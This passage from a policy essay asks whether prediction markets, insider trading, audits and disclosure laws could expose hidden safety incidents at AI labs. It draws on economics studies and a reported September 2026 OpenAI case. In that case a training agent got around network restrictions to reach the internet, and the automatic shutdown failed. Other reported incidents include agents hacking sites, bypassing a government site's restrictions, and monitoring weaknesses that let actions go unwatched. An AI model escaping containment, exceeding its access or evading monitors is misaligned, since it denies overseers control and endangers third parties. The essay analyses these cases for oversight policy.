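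The natural reply is to require companies to run the tests as well as disclose the results. SB 53 does this only indirectly, by holding a large lab to its own safety framework, which the lab can rewrite to promise fewer tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, KQED reports. A regulator could instead set a minimum list of tests and searches, including a regular search of test logs for break-ins like the one Anthropic missed.

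Outside auditors could check whether a lab had run those searches and reported what it found. SB 53 only requires a lab to describe its approach to using third parties. An earlier draft would have made independent audits compulsory from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The European code generally expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company accepts embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors do.

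An audit's accuracy depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less. AI labs are harder to audit than industrial plants, and few people outside the labs have the skills, so a regulator that assigned auditors at random would have few to choose from.

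## Evidence on whether insiders' trades make prices more accurate

Supporters of tradable disclosure hope that the public can learn from a market price what regulators and auditors would miss or learn too late. This works only if insiders' trades push the price toward the truth, and far enough for outsiders to notice. Economists use the term "price informativeness" for how closely a price tracks what is true or will happen. They have studied it in share prices for decades and recently begun to study it on Polymarket, but nobody appears to have measured it for contracts on AI labs.

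### Illegal trades in shares

Much of the evidence that illegal trades move share prices comes from cases in which the traders were caught. Meulbroek (1992), in *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading*, studied 320 cases that the SEC brought between 1980 and 1989. For each share, Meulbroek compared the days on which insiders traded with nearby days that had neither insider trading nor news, after allowing for movements in the whole market. On average, the price moved an extra 3% on days when insiders traded. Almost half of the rise before a takeover announcement came on those days.

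Insiders may not have caused all of that movement. They might have bought on days when rumors were spreading, or when heavy trading made their orders easier to hide. The sample also probably exaggerates the effect, because a sharp rise just before an announcement is one reason regulators look for insiders.

Chakravarty and McConnell (1999), in *Does Insider Trading Really Move Stock Prices?*, pointed out another problem with Meulbroek's study, which compared days of insider buying with ordinary days, when other people were both buying and selling. Any large purchase tends to raise a price, so it is fairer to compare an insider's purchases with other people's purchases.

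Chakravarty and McConnell compared the effect of an insider's purchases with that of other people's purchases, using the trades of Ivan Boesky, a speculator who bought 1.7 million shares of the food company Carnation in the summer of 1984 and later admitted having had inside information about a takeover. The price rose from $59.75 to $75.50 before Nestlé announced that it would pay $83. The price tended to rise in the hours when Boesky bought, but the two economists could not distinguish the effect of his purchases from that of other people's. They had reached a more favorable conclusion about insider trading from the same trades two years earlier, and said in a footnote that they personally wanted it legalized.

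This result damages Manne's argument less than it seems to. Boesky's buying did move the price toward $83, and unlike other traders, someone who knows the answer will always push the price in the right direction. Some of the other buyers may also have been copying Boesky, since magazines of the time described people who tried to track such trades. The study also covers only one share, and a quarter of the trading days are missing from its data. Still, it suggests that other traders reacted to the buying itself and did not recognize the knowledge behind it. Someone watching a contract on a lab's next model would have the same difficulty recognizing informed trades.

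### What happened when countries enforced a ban

Studies of single cases can't show whether prices would be less accurate if insiders stopped trading, because other people might then do more research. Economists have therefore compared countries before and after they began to enforce bans on insider trading.

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. The cost of equity, which is the return investors demand for holding a country's shares, did not change when a country passed a ban but fell significantly after the first prosecution. In *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (2009), they found that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed a ban and didn't enforce it. One plausible reason is that honest insiders obey such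 a law and leave the profits to dishonest ones. A lab that forbids betting but never checks could have the same problem.

A lower cost of equity shows that investors felt safer, but it doesn't show that prices became more accurate. Fernandes and Ferreira (2009), in *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, tried to measure accuracy in 48 countries between 1980 and 2003. They split each stock's price movements into a part that followed the market and a part specific to the company, which averaged about 56% of the total. They treated a higher percentage as a sign that traders were acting on facts about that company instead of buying and selling everything together.

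After the first prosecution, this figure rose in developed countries but did not change significantly in emerging markets. Fernandes and Ferreira argue that it rose because insiders had been crowding out other researchers. An analyst has little reason to spend months studying a company if an executive who already has the answer can always trade first, so banning the executive can bring in several analysts. In emerging markets, they think insiders had been supplying much of the information, and analysts in countries with weak courts and poor financial reporting could not make up for its loss.

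False rumors can also make one company's shares move separately from the market, so the measure is imperfect. Fernandes and Ferreira checked it by testing how well share prices anticipated later earnings, and found the same difference between developed and emerging markets. A country might also start prosecuting insiders while improving its markets in other ways, which would make the effect of prosecution hard to isolate. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* reports that countries with stricter laws generally have more accurate share prices. This problem is bigger for that comparison, because countries with stricter laws often have better courts and accounting too.

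The split between developed and emerging markets suggests that a ban on insider trading makes prices only slightly less accurate when outsiders can find the information themselves. Outsiders can do this to some extent for an AI lab's launch dates, but they can't discover a failed test that the lab has kept secret. In that respect a lab is more like a company in an emerging market, and if its insiders can't trade, the market might lose information that nobody else can supply. This is only an analogy, though, because Fernandes and Ferreira studied shares, not event contracts.

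### The skilled few on Polymarket

Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School and several colleagues studied all trading on Polymarket from 2023 to 2025, which covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. For each account, they kept the events, sizes, prices and times of its trades, but flipped a coin for each event to decide whether the account had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times and called the account a skilled winner if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions.

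Only 3.14% of accounts passed. According to Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, this minority generates most of the price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. Their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. The majority did most of the trading without making prices more accurate, and their losses paid for the minority's profits.

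A 5% cutoff lets through about one in 20 people who are purely guessing, so the 3.14% figure is weak evidence on its own. But some people on Polymarket are evidently better than others, because 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on a separate set, when only about 5% of guessers would. The comparable figure for mutual fund managers is around 10%.

The skilled accounts needn't belong to insiders. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency make up about 90% of the trading volume, and a skilled account might belong to someone who reads basketball injury reports faster than everyone else or has built a good weather model. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi's customers pay too much for "Yes". If Polymarket's customers do too, a trader who routinely sells them "Yes" would look skilled without knowing much about the events.

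Akey, Grégoire and colleagues lean toward this kind of explanation in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026). They analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them. Traders' results were only modestly persistent from month to month, perhaps because of which accounts stayed in the sample. They also examined the most successful accounts closely and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' performance.

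Large profits are a poor sign of skill. About 69% of all gains went to accounts whose profits could have been luck, and ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled under Gomez-Cram's test. With so many accounts, some will have very good records by chance. If 1.72 million people each guessed ten coin tosses, about 1,700 of them would get all ten right.

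The test also can't identify someone who bets on a single secret. Someone guessing would win one bet at even odds half the time, and the chance of winning every bet by luck falls below 5% only after five bets. The researchers therefore tested only accounts that had traded on at least ten events, which would exclude an engineer who opened an account to bet on one launch.

### Searching for insiders

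To find people like that engineer, Gomez-Cram's team used a separate rule. It flagged an account if the owner opened it in the seven days before an event, traded at least $1,000 on that event and nothing on any other, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. The rule identified 1,950 possible insiders. Their average profit was about $15,000, but half made less than $2,800.

The net buying of these accounts predicted the next change in price, and it predicted the final outcome much more strongly (the *t*-statistics were 2.54 and 8.65, where about 2 is the usual threshold for taking a result seriously). These results do not prove that insiders inform the market, because the rule admits only accounts that made money, so nearly all of them must have bet on the right side. The results would look much the same if the 1,950 accounts had no inside information and were just lucky.

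Heavier trading by the flagged accounts did not significantly reduce the error in prices, even though the accounts were selected for being right. They may have been too few and too small to matter across more than 200,000 markets, and bigger bets might have had more effect.

Nechepurenko lists several innocent reasons an account might fit the rule. The owner might be a newcomer drawn in by a famous event, or a regular trader who uses a new account each time for privacy. Some people open accounts to collect promotional rewards, and others run a bot for one event and then switch it off. Someone might have read public news before other traders reacted to it. As with the wallets that Unusual Whales flagged, nobody knows how many of the 1,950 belong to insiders.

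In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each account's trading in each market on five signals: the size of the bet compared with other people's bets, its size compared with the account's usual bets, its profit, how close to the event it was placed, and how consistently the account bet in one direction. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profits.

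The average profit is about $680 per flagged combination, which is small if these traders held valuable secrets. The win rate is also high partly because profit is one of the five signals used to flag combinations. But Mitts and Ofir left out positions below $500 and could not detect insiders who deliberately bet small, so they regard $143 million as a lower bound.

In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen" and says it can't show that any particular trader obtained information improperly. He also counts people who built detailed models of the 2024 presidential election as having nonpublic information, because nobody else had their forecasts. This is reasonable for a study of informed trading, but it means the $143 million is not an estimate of what employees made from their employers' secrets.

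Nor do profits show that a market became more accurate, since an insider earns most when the price stays wrong during the buying.

### Measuring the prices themselves

Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, selected trades by timing and size rather than by whether the trader had won. They assembled 1.2 billion trade records from November 2022 to April 2026 and picked out the first large trade in each market, defined as one of at least $100 and among the largest tenth of that market's trades. If insiders often arrive early and bet heavily, these trades should be right unusually often. They were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. When Qin and Yang raised the minimum to $500, the figure fell to 51.6%.

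The result would also be 52.3% if about 4% of these traders knew the answer and the rest did no better than everyone else. So some of them may well be insiders, but an observer can learn almost nothing from a large early bet alone.

Qin and Yang also looked at whether prices were less accurate in markets with more one-sided trading, which economists often treat as a sign of informed traders. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the price and the final result. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Among 1,019 markets, completely one-sided trading was associated with a Brier score 0.198 higher than perfectly balanced trading, a very large difference on that scale.

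This result is limited evidence against insider trading. Insiders have most to gain where the price is badly wrong, so the errors may attract insiders rather than result from their trading. One-sided trading can also come from an enthusiastic crowd with no information. Markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices had smaller errors, which Qin and Yang attribute to well-informed specialists in obscure markets. Their data therefore contain some evidence for each side. They had a usable measure of one-sidedness in only three of eight categories, and not in the category that includes contracts on AI models.

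Another way to study prices is to ask how much of the news they contained before it broke. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes an Information Leakage Score for this:

*Score* = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

Suppose a contract on a model release opens at $0.20, trades at $0.60 just before the lab announces the release, and pays $1. Before the announcement, the price rose by 40 of the 80 cents between its opening level and the payout, so the score is 0.5. A score near zero means the announcement surprised traders, and a negative score means the price had been moving away from the final payout.

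The score depends on when the news broke, which is hard to determine. For one contract with $269 million in trades, Nechepurenko got a score of 0.113 using the time of the event from news reports, but −0.331 using a time one hour before the contract was settled.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applied a version of the score to 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events. Only 88 produced a score, and 12 of those scores held up when the time of the news was shifted slightly. Of 32 markets from publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading, only one could be scored. It concerned American regulators' approval of a Bitcoin fund, and about 1% of the price movement happened before the news. In many of the other cases, the contract's wording was too vague to determine when the event had occurred.

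The typical scores were negative, partly because a contract with a deadline loses value while nothing happens. After a correction for this, the typical score for formal regulatory decisions since 2024 was close to zero, but the one for regulatory announcements was still clearly negative. These figures don't support the idea that prices routinely reveal secrets early, though there were too few usable markets to rule it out. Even a high score wouldn't show whether insiders or well-read outsiders had moved the price.

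### What an observer learns from a burst of buying

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a lab will release a new model this month, and then a group of new accounts suddenly buys "Yes". How much you should change your estimate depends on how often such bursts of buying happen when a launch is coming and how often they happen when one isn't.

Suppose bursts come before 60% of launches and also occur in 5% of months without a launch. In 1,000 similar months, there would be 100 launches, 60 of them preceded by a burst, and 45 false bursts in the other 900 months. A launch would follow 60 of the 105 bursts, so the chance of a launch after a burst is about 57%.

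If false bursts occur in 20% of months without a launch, there will be 180 of them. Only 60 of the 240 bursts are then real, so the chance of a launch given a burst is 25%. The insiders behave the same way in both cases, but the observer learns much less in this one because other people produce similar bursts more often.

The rate of false bursts also determines whether the market becomes more accurate. The table uses the Brier score to measure accuracy, on the assumption that traders set the price at their estimate of the probability.

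| | Price after a burst | True chance after a burst | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders ignore bursts | $0.10 | 57% or 25% | 0.090 |
| False bursts in 5% of months, and traders know it | $0.57 | 57% | 0.064 |
| False bursts in 20% of months, and traders know it | $0.25 | 25% | 0.083 |
| False bursts in 20% of months, but traders assume 5% | $0.57 | 25% | 0.108 |

When false bursts are rare, paying attention to bursts cuts the error in the price by almost a third. When false bursts are common, the gain is small, and traders who don't realize how common they are make the price less accurate than if they had ignored all bursts. The Discord users who urge each other to copy suspicious accounts could cause this, since they create more bursts and overreact to them.

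In this example, a lack of new accounts is less informative than a burst of them. If none appear, the chance of a launch falls only from 10% to about 4% or 5%, because insiders often don't bet.

The 60%, 5% and 20% are invented, and nobody seems to know the real figures. Researchers could estimate them for AI launches fairly easily, because Polymarket's trades and the labs' release dates are public. They would need to define a burst before looking at the results, then count how many bursts were followed by a launch and how many were not.

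### Launch dates and other secrets

Insiders plausibly sometimes move prices in the right direction on launch dates. The share studies show prices rising while people with inside information buy. Bartlett and O'Hara estimated that informed trading on Kalshi moved prices more in contracts about a single company or person than in contracts on broader questions, and a launch contract is about a single company.

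It is much less clear that a launch market with insiders is more accurate than one without them. Skilled outsiders already do much to set prices on Polymarket, and research on developed stock markets suggests they might work harder if they didn't have to compete with employees. A fair test would compare similar launch contracts before and after a site began seriously enforcing its ban, much as Fernandes and Ferreira compared countries.

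None of these studies shows how well a price would reveal a dangerous capability or a hidden incident. Fernandes and Ferreira's results for emerging markets give some reason to expect insiders to matter more in these cases, because outsiders have so little other information. But researchers can judge a price's accuracy only by comparing it with what happened, and they may never learn what happened in a hidden incident.

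## Whether a market could reveal a safety incident

A contract on a safety incident pays out only if the incident becomes public before the contract expires, because an exchange can't pay out on an incident that nobody outside the lab has heard of. The contract's price therefore reflects both the chance that an incident occurred and the chance that it will become public in time.

### What the contract needs

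The essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes bets on how AI will affect jobs and wages, and gives four tests for a workable contract. People must be able to check the outcome. Somebody must keep publishing the underlying figures, measured the same way, until the contract ends. The quantity being bet on should be too large for any trader to shift, and enough people must care about it to trade. Official employment figures for a large occupation pass the first three tests, but anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure fails the second.

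Most hidden incidents at a lab fail it too. The exceptions are incidents where a victim or government tester has its own evidence, as Hugging Face did when it detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

The exchange also has to decide what counts as an incident. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. With so many cases, a contract on whether OpenAI will disclose *any* incident this quarter would trade close to $1, and an employee who knew of a serious one could earn almost nothing by buying it. A contract on something specific, such as a model breaking into a hospital's computers, might trade at two cents and pay such an employee very well. But someone has to think of listing that contract first, and an employee who asked the exchange for it would give away much of the secret.

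Careful wording may not be enough even for a public event. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) traces the price of a contract, with $269 million traded, on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. US forces carried out a rescue operation inside Iran on 3 April, and eight independent sources confirmed it. The price averaged 26 cents that day but was under two cents two days later, apparently because traders had decided that a rescue didn't count. The contract resolved "Yes" on 9 April, when the price was about a tenth of a cent.

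Someone who knew about the operation in advance and bought would have been right, but their position would first have lost nearly all its value. Anyone relying on the price would have concluded that no troops had gone in. Traders could easily have the same kind of argument about a safety incident, such as whether a model has "escaped" if it reached one outside website for an hour.

### A bet on a hidden incident

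Few people have a reason to bet against an insider on whether a lab will admit to a failed test, so a sponsor would probably have to supply the money. One way to do this is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, in which the sponsor funds an automatic dealer that always offers to trade and raises the price a little with each purchase.

The rule treats the current price as a forecast and scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Each trader replaces the previous forecast with a new one and, once the outcome is known, collects the improvement in the score or pays for the deterioration. The sponsor chooses a subsidy parameter, *b*, that converts the score into dollars. With ln for the natural logarithm, a trader who moves the price ends up with:

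*Profit if the contract pays* = *b* × ln(new price ÷ old price)

*Profit if it doesn't* = *b* × ln((1 − new price) ÷ (1 − old price))

Suppose *b* is $10,000 and a contract trading at $0.10 pays $1 if a lab publicly confirms a break-in by one of its models before the end of the month. An employee knows for certain from the logs that a break-in happened and moves the price to $0.95. The employee gains $22,513 if the contract pays and loses $28,904 if it doesn't.

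The move takes 51,417 contracts, which cost $28,904, or about 56 cents each, so it is worthwhile only if the news is more than 56% likely to come out by the end of the month. Even a trader who is certain about the break-in would expect to lose money if the lab is likely to keep quiet.

In every row of this table, the employee knows that the break-in has happened. The employee does best by moving the price exactly to the chance of publicity, because every contract beyond that point costs more than it pays on average. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when, as here, a forecaster expects the highest score only by giving an honest probability.

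| Chance that it becomes public in time | Most profitable price | Expected profit at that price | Expected profit from moving to $0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.02 | $513 | −$27,875 |
| 10% | $0.10 | $0 | −$23,762 |
| 30% | $0.30 | $1,537 | −$13,479 |
| 60% | $0.60 | $7,507 | $1,946 |
| 95% | $0.95 | $19,942 | $19,942 |

The first row is the most troubling for supporters of tradable disclosure. An employee who knows that the lab will almost certainly hide the break-in makes money by betting *against* the contract. That trade lowers the price from $0.10 to $0.02, which makes outsiders feel safer.

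A price of $0.30 is also hard to interpret. It could mean that a break-in certainly happened and has a 30% chance of getting out, or that there is a 30% chance of a break-in that the lab would announce the same day. A regulator would want to act very differently in the two cases. The better a lab is at keeping secrets, the closer the price after a serious incident will be to the price when nothing has happened.

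The employee can change the odds by leaking the news, though. Buying 13,499 contracts for $2,513 moves the price to $0.30 and earns a profit of $10,986 if the news comes out. The expected profit is only $1,537 because the news probably won't come out. If the employee then sends the logs to a reporter, the $10,986 is nearly certain. An employee who planned to leak from the start would push the price to $0.95 first and make $22,513.

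A market could expose a hidden incident this way, but people would learn about it from the leaked logs. The contract would reward leaking by paying anyone who bought before the leak.

### What a subsidy buys

With *b* at $10,000 and a starting price of $0.10, the sponsor can lose at most $23,026 if the contract pays and $1,054 if it doesn't. A charity could afford hundreds of such contracts.

Much of the money might go to people who reveal nothing. Suppose the insider moves the price to $0.30 and the lab later announces the break-in. The first person to read the announcement can buy until the price is nearly $1 and make about $12,040, more than the insider's $10,986, just by trading a few seconds before everyone else. A sponsor can suspend trading before an announcement only if it is scheduled, and labs don't schedule announcements of break-ins.

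The insider's reward is also small compared with a salary and equity at a frontier lab. To offer an expected profit of $100,000 to an employee who thinks the chance of publicity is 30%, the sponsor would have to raise *b* to about $651,000 and risk losing $1.5 million. If all went well, the employee would move the price from $0.10 to $0.30.

Exchanges can also pay traders directly for posting offers, which makes a market easier to use without an automatic dealer. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* favors this kind of sponsorship, which Polymarket already offers, but says nobody has a good sense of how much money it would take. It suggests AI labs as sponsors because they have large budgets and want forecasts. That seems reasonable for contracts on employment, but a lab that sponsored contracts on its own incidents would be paying people to expose it, so it would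 have a strong incentive to fund only contracts that couldn't harm it.

### Whether and when

Exchanges often list the same question with several deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls such a series a deadline ladder and uses it to separate what traders know about whether an event will happen from what they know about when.

On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at $0.20, the one for 31 March at $0.63 and the one for 31 December at $0.75. Traders evidently thought a strike that year was likely, but dividing $0.20 by $0.75 shows they saw only about a 27% chance that it would happen by the end of February if one happened that year. By the day before the strike, the February contract had fallen to $0.07.

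Fan and colleagues read 338 ladders on geopolitical conflicts this way and found that only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, though the data are also consistent with none. They also dated 208 unscheduled events by the first news report. Among the events that people were already trading, the main contract stood at $0.50 or more a day earlier in 56% of cases, compared with 100% for 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates everyone knew. Prices were especially poor at predicting military strikes, with a median of $0.32 the day before, compared with $0.97 for talks and meetings.

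Some traders seemed to know when events would happen. Six new accounts reportedly made about $1.2 million in the hours before the strike on Iran, and Fan and colleagues estimate that between 7% and 11% of the accounts active in at least ten ladders had real skill at timing. Yet adding those accounts' recent purchases to current prices did not improve forecasts of whether an event would happen within three days, so whatever they knew was either already reflected in the price or too weak to detect.

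Like a military strike, a safety incident is known to few people and has no announced date. But a strike usually becomes public within hours, while a lab can keep an incident secret for months, so traders also have to forecast the disclosure. If someone at Anthropic had noticed the January 2026 break-in at the time and bet on its disclosure, they would have lost money on a contract with a June deadline, because the company published the case in September. They would have made money on a contract with a December deadline, but an official who saw its price rise in February would not have known whether the matter was urgent.

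An exchange could set two dates in a contract, which might pay if a break-in happens by 30 June and becomes public by the following June. That would protect an insider against a slow announcement, but it would tie up everyone's money for longer. Reading the whole ladder also helps a little. When Fan and colleagues set the warning level to catch half of the events due within a week, most warnings were false, but 26.5% of those from the whole ladder were right, compared with 21.1% from a single contract.

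### Catastrophes nobody could collect on

Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out if humans go extinct, so a seller who takes five cents for one seems to profit without risk. Sellers can therefore push the price toward zero however large the danger is.

Paying the pessimist first gets around part of the problem. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who usually borrows on a credit card might accept those terms without worrying about AI at all, so an observer can learn little about the risk from the terms. The lender must also trust the borrower to repay 13 years later, which works better between two people who know each other than on an exchange.

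The exchange might not survive a smaller catastrophe, even though most traders would. If a trader sees a 4% chance of a disaster and a 50% chance that the exchange could pay afterward, a $1 contract is worth two cents to that trader. The people most worried about AI will tend to be the most pessimistic about getting paid, so the price understates their fears the most.

An exchange could offer contracts on warning signs instead. For example, it could take bets on how many incident reports California counts each year and settle those bets with the state's official summary, which should begin in January 2027. But the summary won't name the labs, and with so few companies reporting, one manager's decision about whether to file a report could determine the result.

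### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's second pause in training shows how much each route might have added in a real case. On Sunday, 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no live internet access got around the company's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the pause to its other work with its most capable models.

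| What happened | When | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause, after the Hugging Face attack | From late July, for two weeks | 18 August | OpenAI's announcement |
| An agent reached the internet | 20 September | 25 September | OpenAI's technical report |
| Second, wider pause | Soon after the incident | 25 September | The same report and a staff member's post on X |
| Training resumed | 1 October | 23 October | OpenAI's announcement |

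*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) covers the disclosure on 25 September, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) covers the one in October. The exact start of the wider pause is unclear. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (Prokerala, 2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "subsequently decided" on the wider pause after stopping the affected run.

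Outsiders therefore waited five days to hear about the incident and 22 days to hear that training had restarted. The first delay was short partly because of a promise OpenAI had made on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company said it would publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The oldest of the six cases it released with the framework dated from the previous October.

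After the August announcement, an exchange could easily have thought to list a contract on whether OpenAI would announce another pause by 30 September. Suppose it had traded at $0.10, with the same $10,000 subsidy parameter. Everyone whose work on the strongest models had stopped would have known about both the pause and the new promise to publish. Six business days after the incident was Monday, 28 September, so an employee might well have put the chance of an announcement in time at 80%. Moving the price to $0.80 would have given them an expected profit of $13,627.

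The public could then have had a hint as much as five days early, but other news that week would have made it hard to interpret. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. An outsider who read that might have bet on a pause too. The price would not have shown which agent had done what, or whether anyone was in danger.

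The bet would have been attractive largely because OpenAI had promised to publish. Complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no deadline. An employee would therefore find it hardest to guess the publication date when an incident has a victim outside the company, and those are the incidents the public most needs to hear about.

A contract on the restart would have been worse. An employee who knew on 1 October that training was running again might have bet that OpenAI would resume it by 15 October. If the rules required public confirmation by that date, the employee would have lost, and the price would have gone to zero even though training had resumed two weeks earlier.

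An employee with access to the logs could have reported the incident to a regulator on 20 September itself and explained what went wrong. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

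A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff would immediately pause a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An investigator could have compared the logs with that promise on the first day and asked why it had failed.

The public might not have heard any sooner, since regulators usually keep such reports confidential, and California's protections would have covered only some of the staff. An employee could also have used OpenAI's framework, which lets anyone at the company flag a case and take it to senior leadership if overruled. Since OpenAI published within five days anyway, a whistleblower could have added more in October. For three weeks outsiders didn't know that training had restarted, so they couldn't ask whether the repairs were good enough. An employee who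 doubted the repairs could have shown a regulator why.

OpenAI published voluntarily, and probably no law required it to report an incident in which nobody was hurt. If California's 15-day rule had applied, the deadline would have been 5 October, ten days after OpenAI's report. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, but a similar deadline would have expired on 23 September if the clock had started with the incident. In both states, the report would have gone to officials first. A law would have helped the public only if it covered near misses and required the company to publish when it stops and restarts training.

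Any such notice would still have relied on the company's own account. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The next day OpenAI announced that it had fixed the flaws it found during the pause, and outsiders had even less evidence for that claim.

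In this case, OpenAI's monitors noticed the incident within minutes, which helped all three routes. In an earlier incident, in June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. An OpenAI employee who knew could have placed a bet or reported it up to three months earlier. But the company has been searching its models' past activity since the Hugging Face attack. If that search uncovered the Medicare incident, no employee could have bet on it or reported it for at least the first few weeks.

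## What rewarding leaks would do to labs and to security

An employee who can profit from a bet on a lab may be able to change what the lab does, or may have a reason to keep quiet about a fault. The bet could also tip off a foreign government, and managers who fear such bets may tell their own staff less. Nobody has documented these harms at an AI lab. The nearest evidence comes from bets on the weather, wars and Bitcoin, and from a leak about AI on a play-money site.

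### Causing the event

Economists call it moral hazard when people are tempted to cause, hide or delay an event because they have money on it. Suppose a contract on a model's release by 31 December trades at $0.90, and an engineer spends $5,000 betting against it at $0.10 per contract. If the model is late, the engineer collects $50,000. The engineer could delay the release without damaging anything by asking for one more round of tests in the last week of December, a request that would look responsible.

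A bet on an incident could reward carelessness. After the automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI in September 2026, staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. There is no sign that anyone involved had bet on the outcome. But an engineer who had could have profited by reacting slowly, and investigators would have struggled to tell the deliberate delay from an honest mistake.

The suspected tampering with a Paris thermometer shows how little money might be enough to tempt someone. On 15 April 2026 a Polymarket trader bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass 64°F (about 18°C), according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden rise that no other weather station in the area picked up, and the trader made $21,398, about 180 times the stake. The bet was 20 times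 the trader's usual size, and the trader later deleted the account.

The French weather service complained to the police after its technicians inspected the station, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), but nobody has publicly proved that anyone touched the sensor. Polymarket now uses a sensor at a different airport. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, according to Mamudi's *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (2026).

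A case from the war in Ukraine is closer to the situation at a lab, because the suspect was an employee. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) is a think tank in Washington whose maps Polymarket has used to settle bets on the fighting. On the night of 15 November 2025, someone there changed the map to show that Russia had taken a key intersection in Myrnohrad. Traders had put $1.3 million into a market on whether Russia would take the town, and some winners stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The change was gone by morning. ISW (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and removed a researcher's name from its website, but there is no public proof that whoever made it had placed a bet.

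Contracts on AI models often depend on a lab's own announcement, so an employee who can publish to the lab's website could do something similar. Google's early release of its search rankings shows that a page can go up by accident and come down within hours.

Exchanges can keep some of these people out. Kalshi fined three congressional candidates for betting on their own elections and suspended them for five years, according to PBS's *Kalshi fines and suspends 3 congressional candidates*. It now checks its customers' names against the payroll records that campaigns must file with the government. WHYY's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* reports that Kalshi has blocked dozens of bets this way since May. Labs don't file public payrolls. They could give exchanges a list of staff, but that wouldn't stop an engineer's friend from placing the bet.

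Better contract design can also help. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. Some traders appear to have bought the contract and then traded Bitcoin itself in the last ten seconds to push its price in their favor. In the windows that the researchers classed as manipulated, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the push went against it, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over two months, 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

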